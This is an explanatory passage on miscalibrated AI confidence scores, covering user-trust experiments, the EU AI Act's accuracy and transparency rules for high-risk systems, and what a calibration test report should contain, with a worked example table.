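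People have trouble telling on their own when an AI's stated confidence is miscalibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants' trust in the confidence scores averaged 4.92 for an overconfident AI and 4.91 for an underconfident one. Participants who received support for judging the AI's calibration trusted the scores less, with averages of 4.18 and 4.26. This is a reason to publish test results next to confidence scores, although lower trust could also make people ignore good answers from an underconfident system.

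People can trust an answer too much even when the confidence figure is hidden, because the explanation also affects their trust. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations, with no confidence figure, still overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Both the figure and the explanation can mislead, so whether to show the figure should depend on a test of the particular service. Showing it will probably help if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones when questions are worded the way the service's users write them. If the figure is 95% almost every time, advising users to check important answers would be more honest.

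A service that shows recalibrated confidence could also tell readers where the number comes from, for example "answers like this one were right 83% of the time in our tests". However, rewording the prompt can still make the recalibrated number inaccurate.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has rules on accuracy and robustness for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it medical questions.

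Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

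Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail.

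Neither article requires a system to show its confidence or sets a limit for calibration error. But if a recruitment tool displays "85% confident" beside a candidate, the deployer has to interpret that figure as part of the output. A reasonable reading is that the provider should explain what 85% means and disclose that the figure changes with the wording of a job advertisement, if tests have shown that it does. If the provider reported only accuracy, the deployer would be unable to judge the confidence figure.

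Regulators can't enforce this reading yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Kim and colleagues advised regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research, because the effect depends heavily on the wording. The later experiments support that advice. Requiring test results to be published would be less risky than requiring a confidence number to be displayed.

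### What a test report should contain

A test report should let another tester repeat the work and let a deployer decide whether the model's stated confidence is good enough for a particular use. It should begin with the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the dates of the runs, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. It should print every prompt in full, including the system prompt, any worked examples and the request for confidence. It should define the confidence scale and say how the program read each figure and handled missing ones.

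The results should appear separately for each version of the prompt. The ten-answer example would look like this, with 95% intervals for overconfidence.

| Result | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 89% | 95% |
| Signed overconfidence | 0.19 (−0.1 to 0.5) | 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55) |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.2315 | 0.2725 |
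| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Answers below 80% | 2 | 0 |
| Errors among them | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last two rows matter most to a company with a review rule, and papers rarely include them. The report should also give a paired interval for each change.

Readers also need to know how much the results vary between runs of the same wording. The example has only one run of each wording, so the report would need a warning that some or all of the six-point rise could be noise.

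For each kind of perturbation, the report should list which part of the prompt the tester changed, how many versions there were, and how many a reviewer rejected for changing the meaning. For an attack, it should also give the number of attempts per question and the results of fresh runs done after the search ended. If the tester added evidence or a user's opinion, the report should include which way confidence should have moved.

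A report should give answer flips their own counts, one for answers that were right at first and one for answers that were wrong. In the example, none of the seven right answers and none of the three wrong answers flipped. With only ten answers, though, the true flip rate could be as high as about 31%.

The number of errors in a test limits how precisely it can estimate the share of errors that a review rule catches. Estimating that share to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. Collecting that many takes about 330 questions if the model is right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 if it is right 95% of the time.
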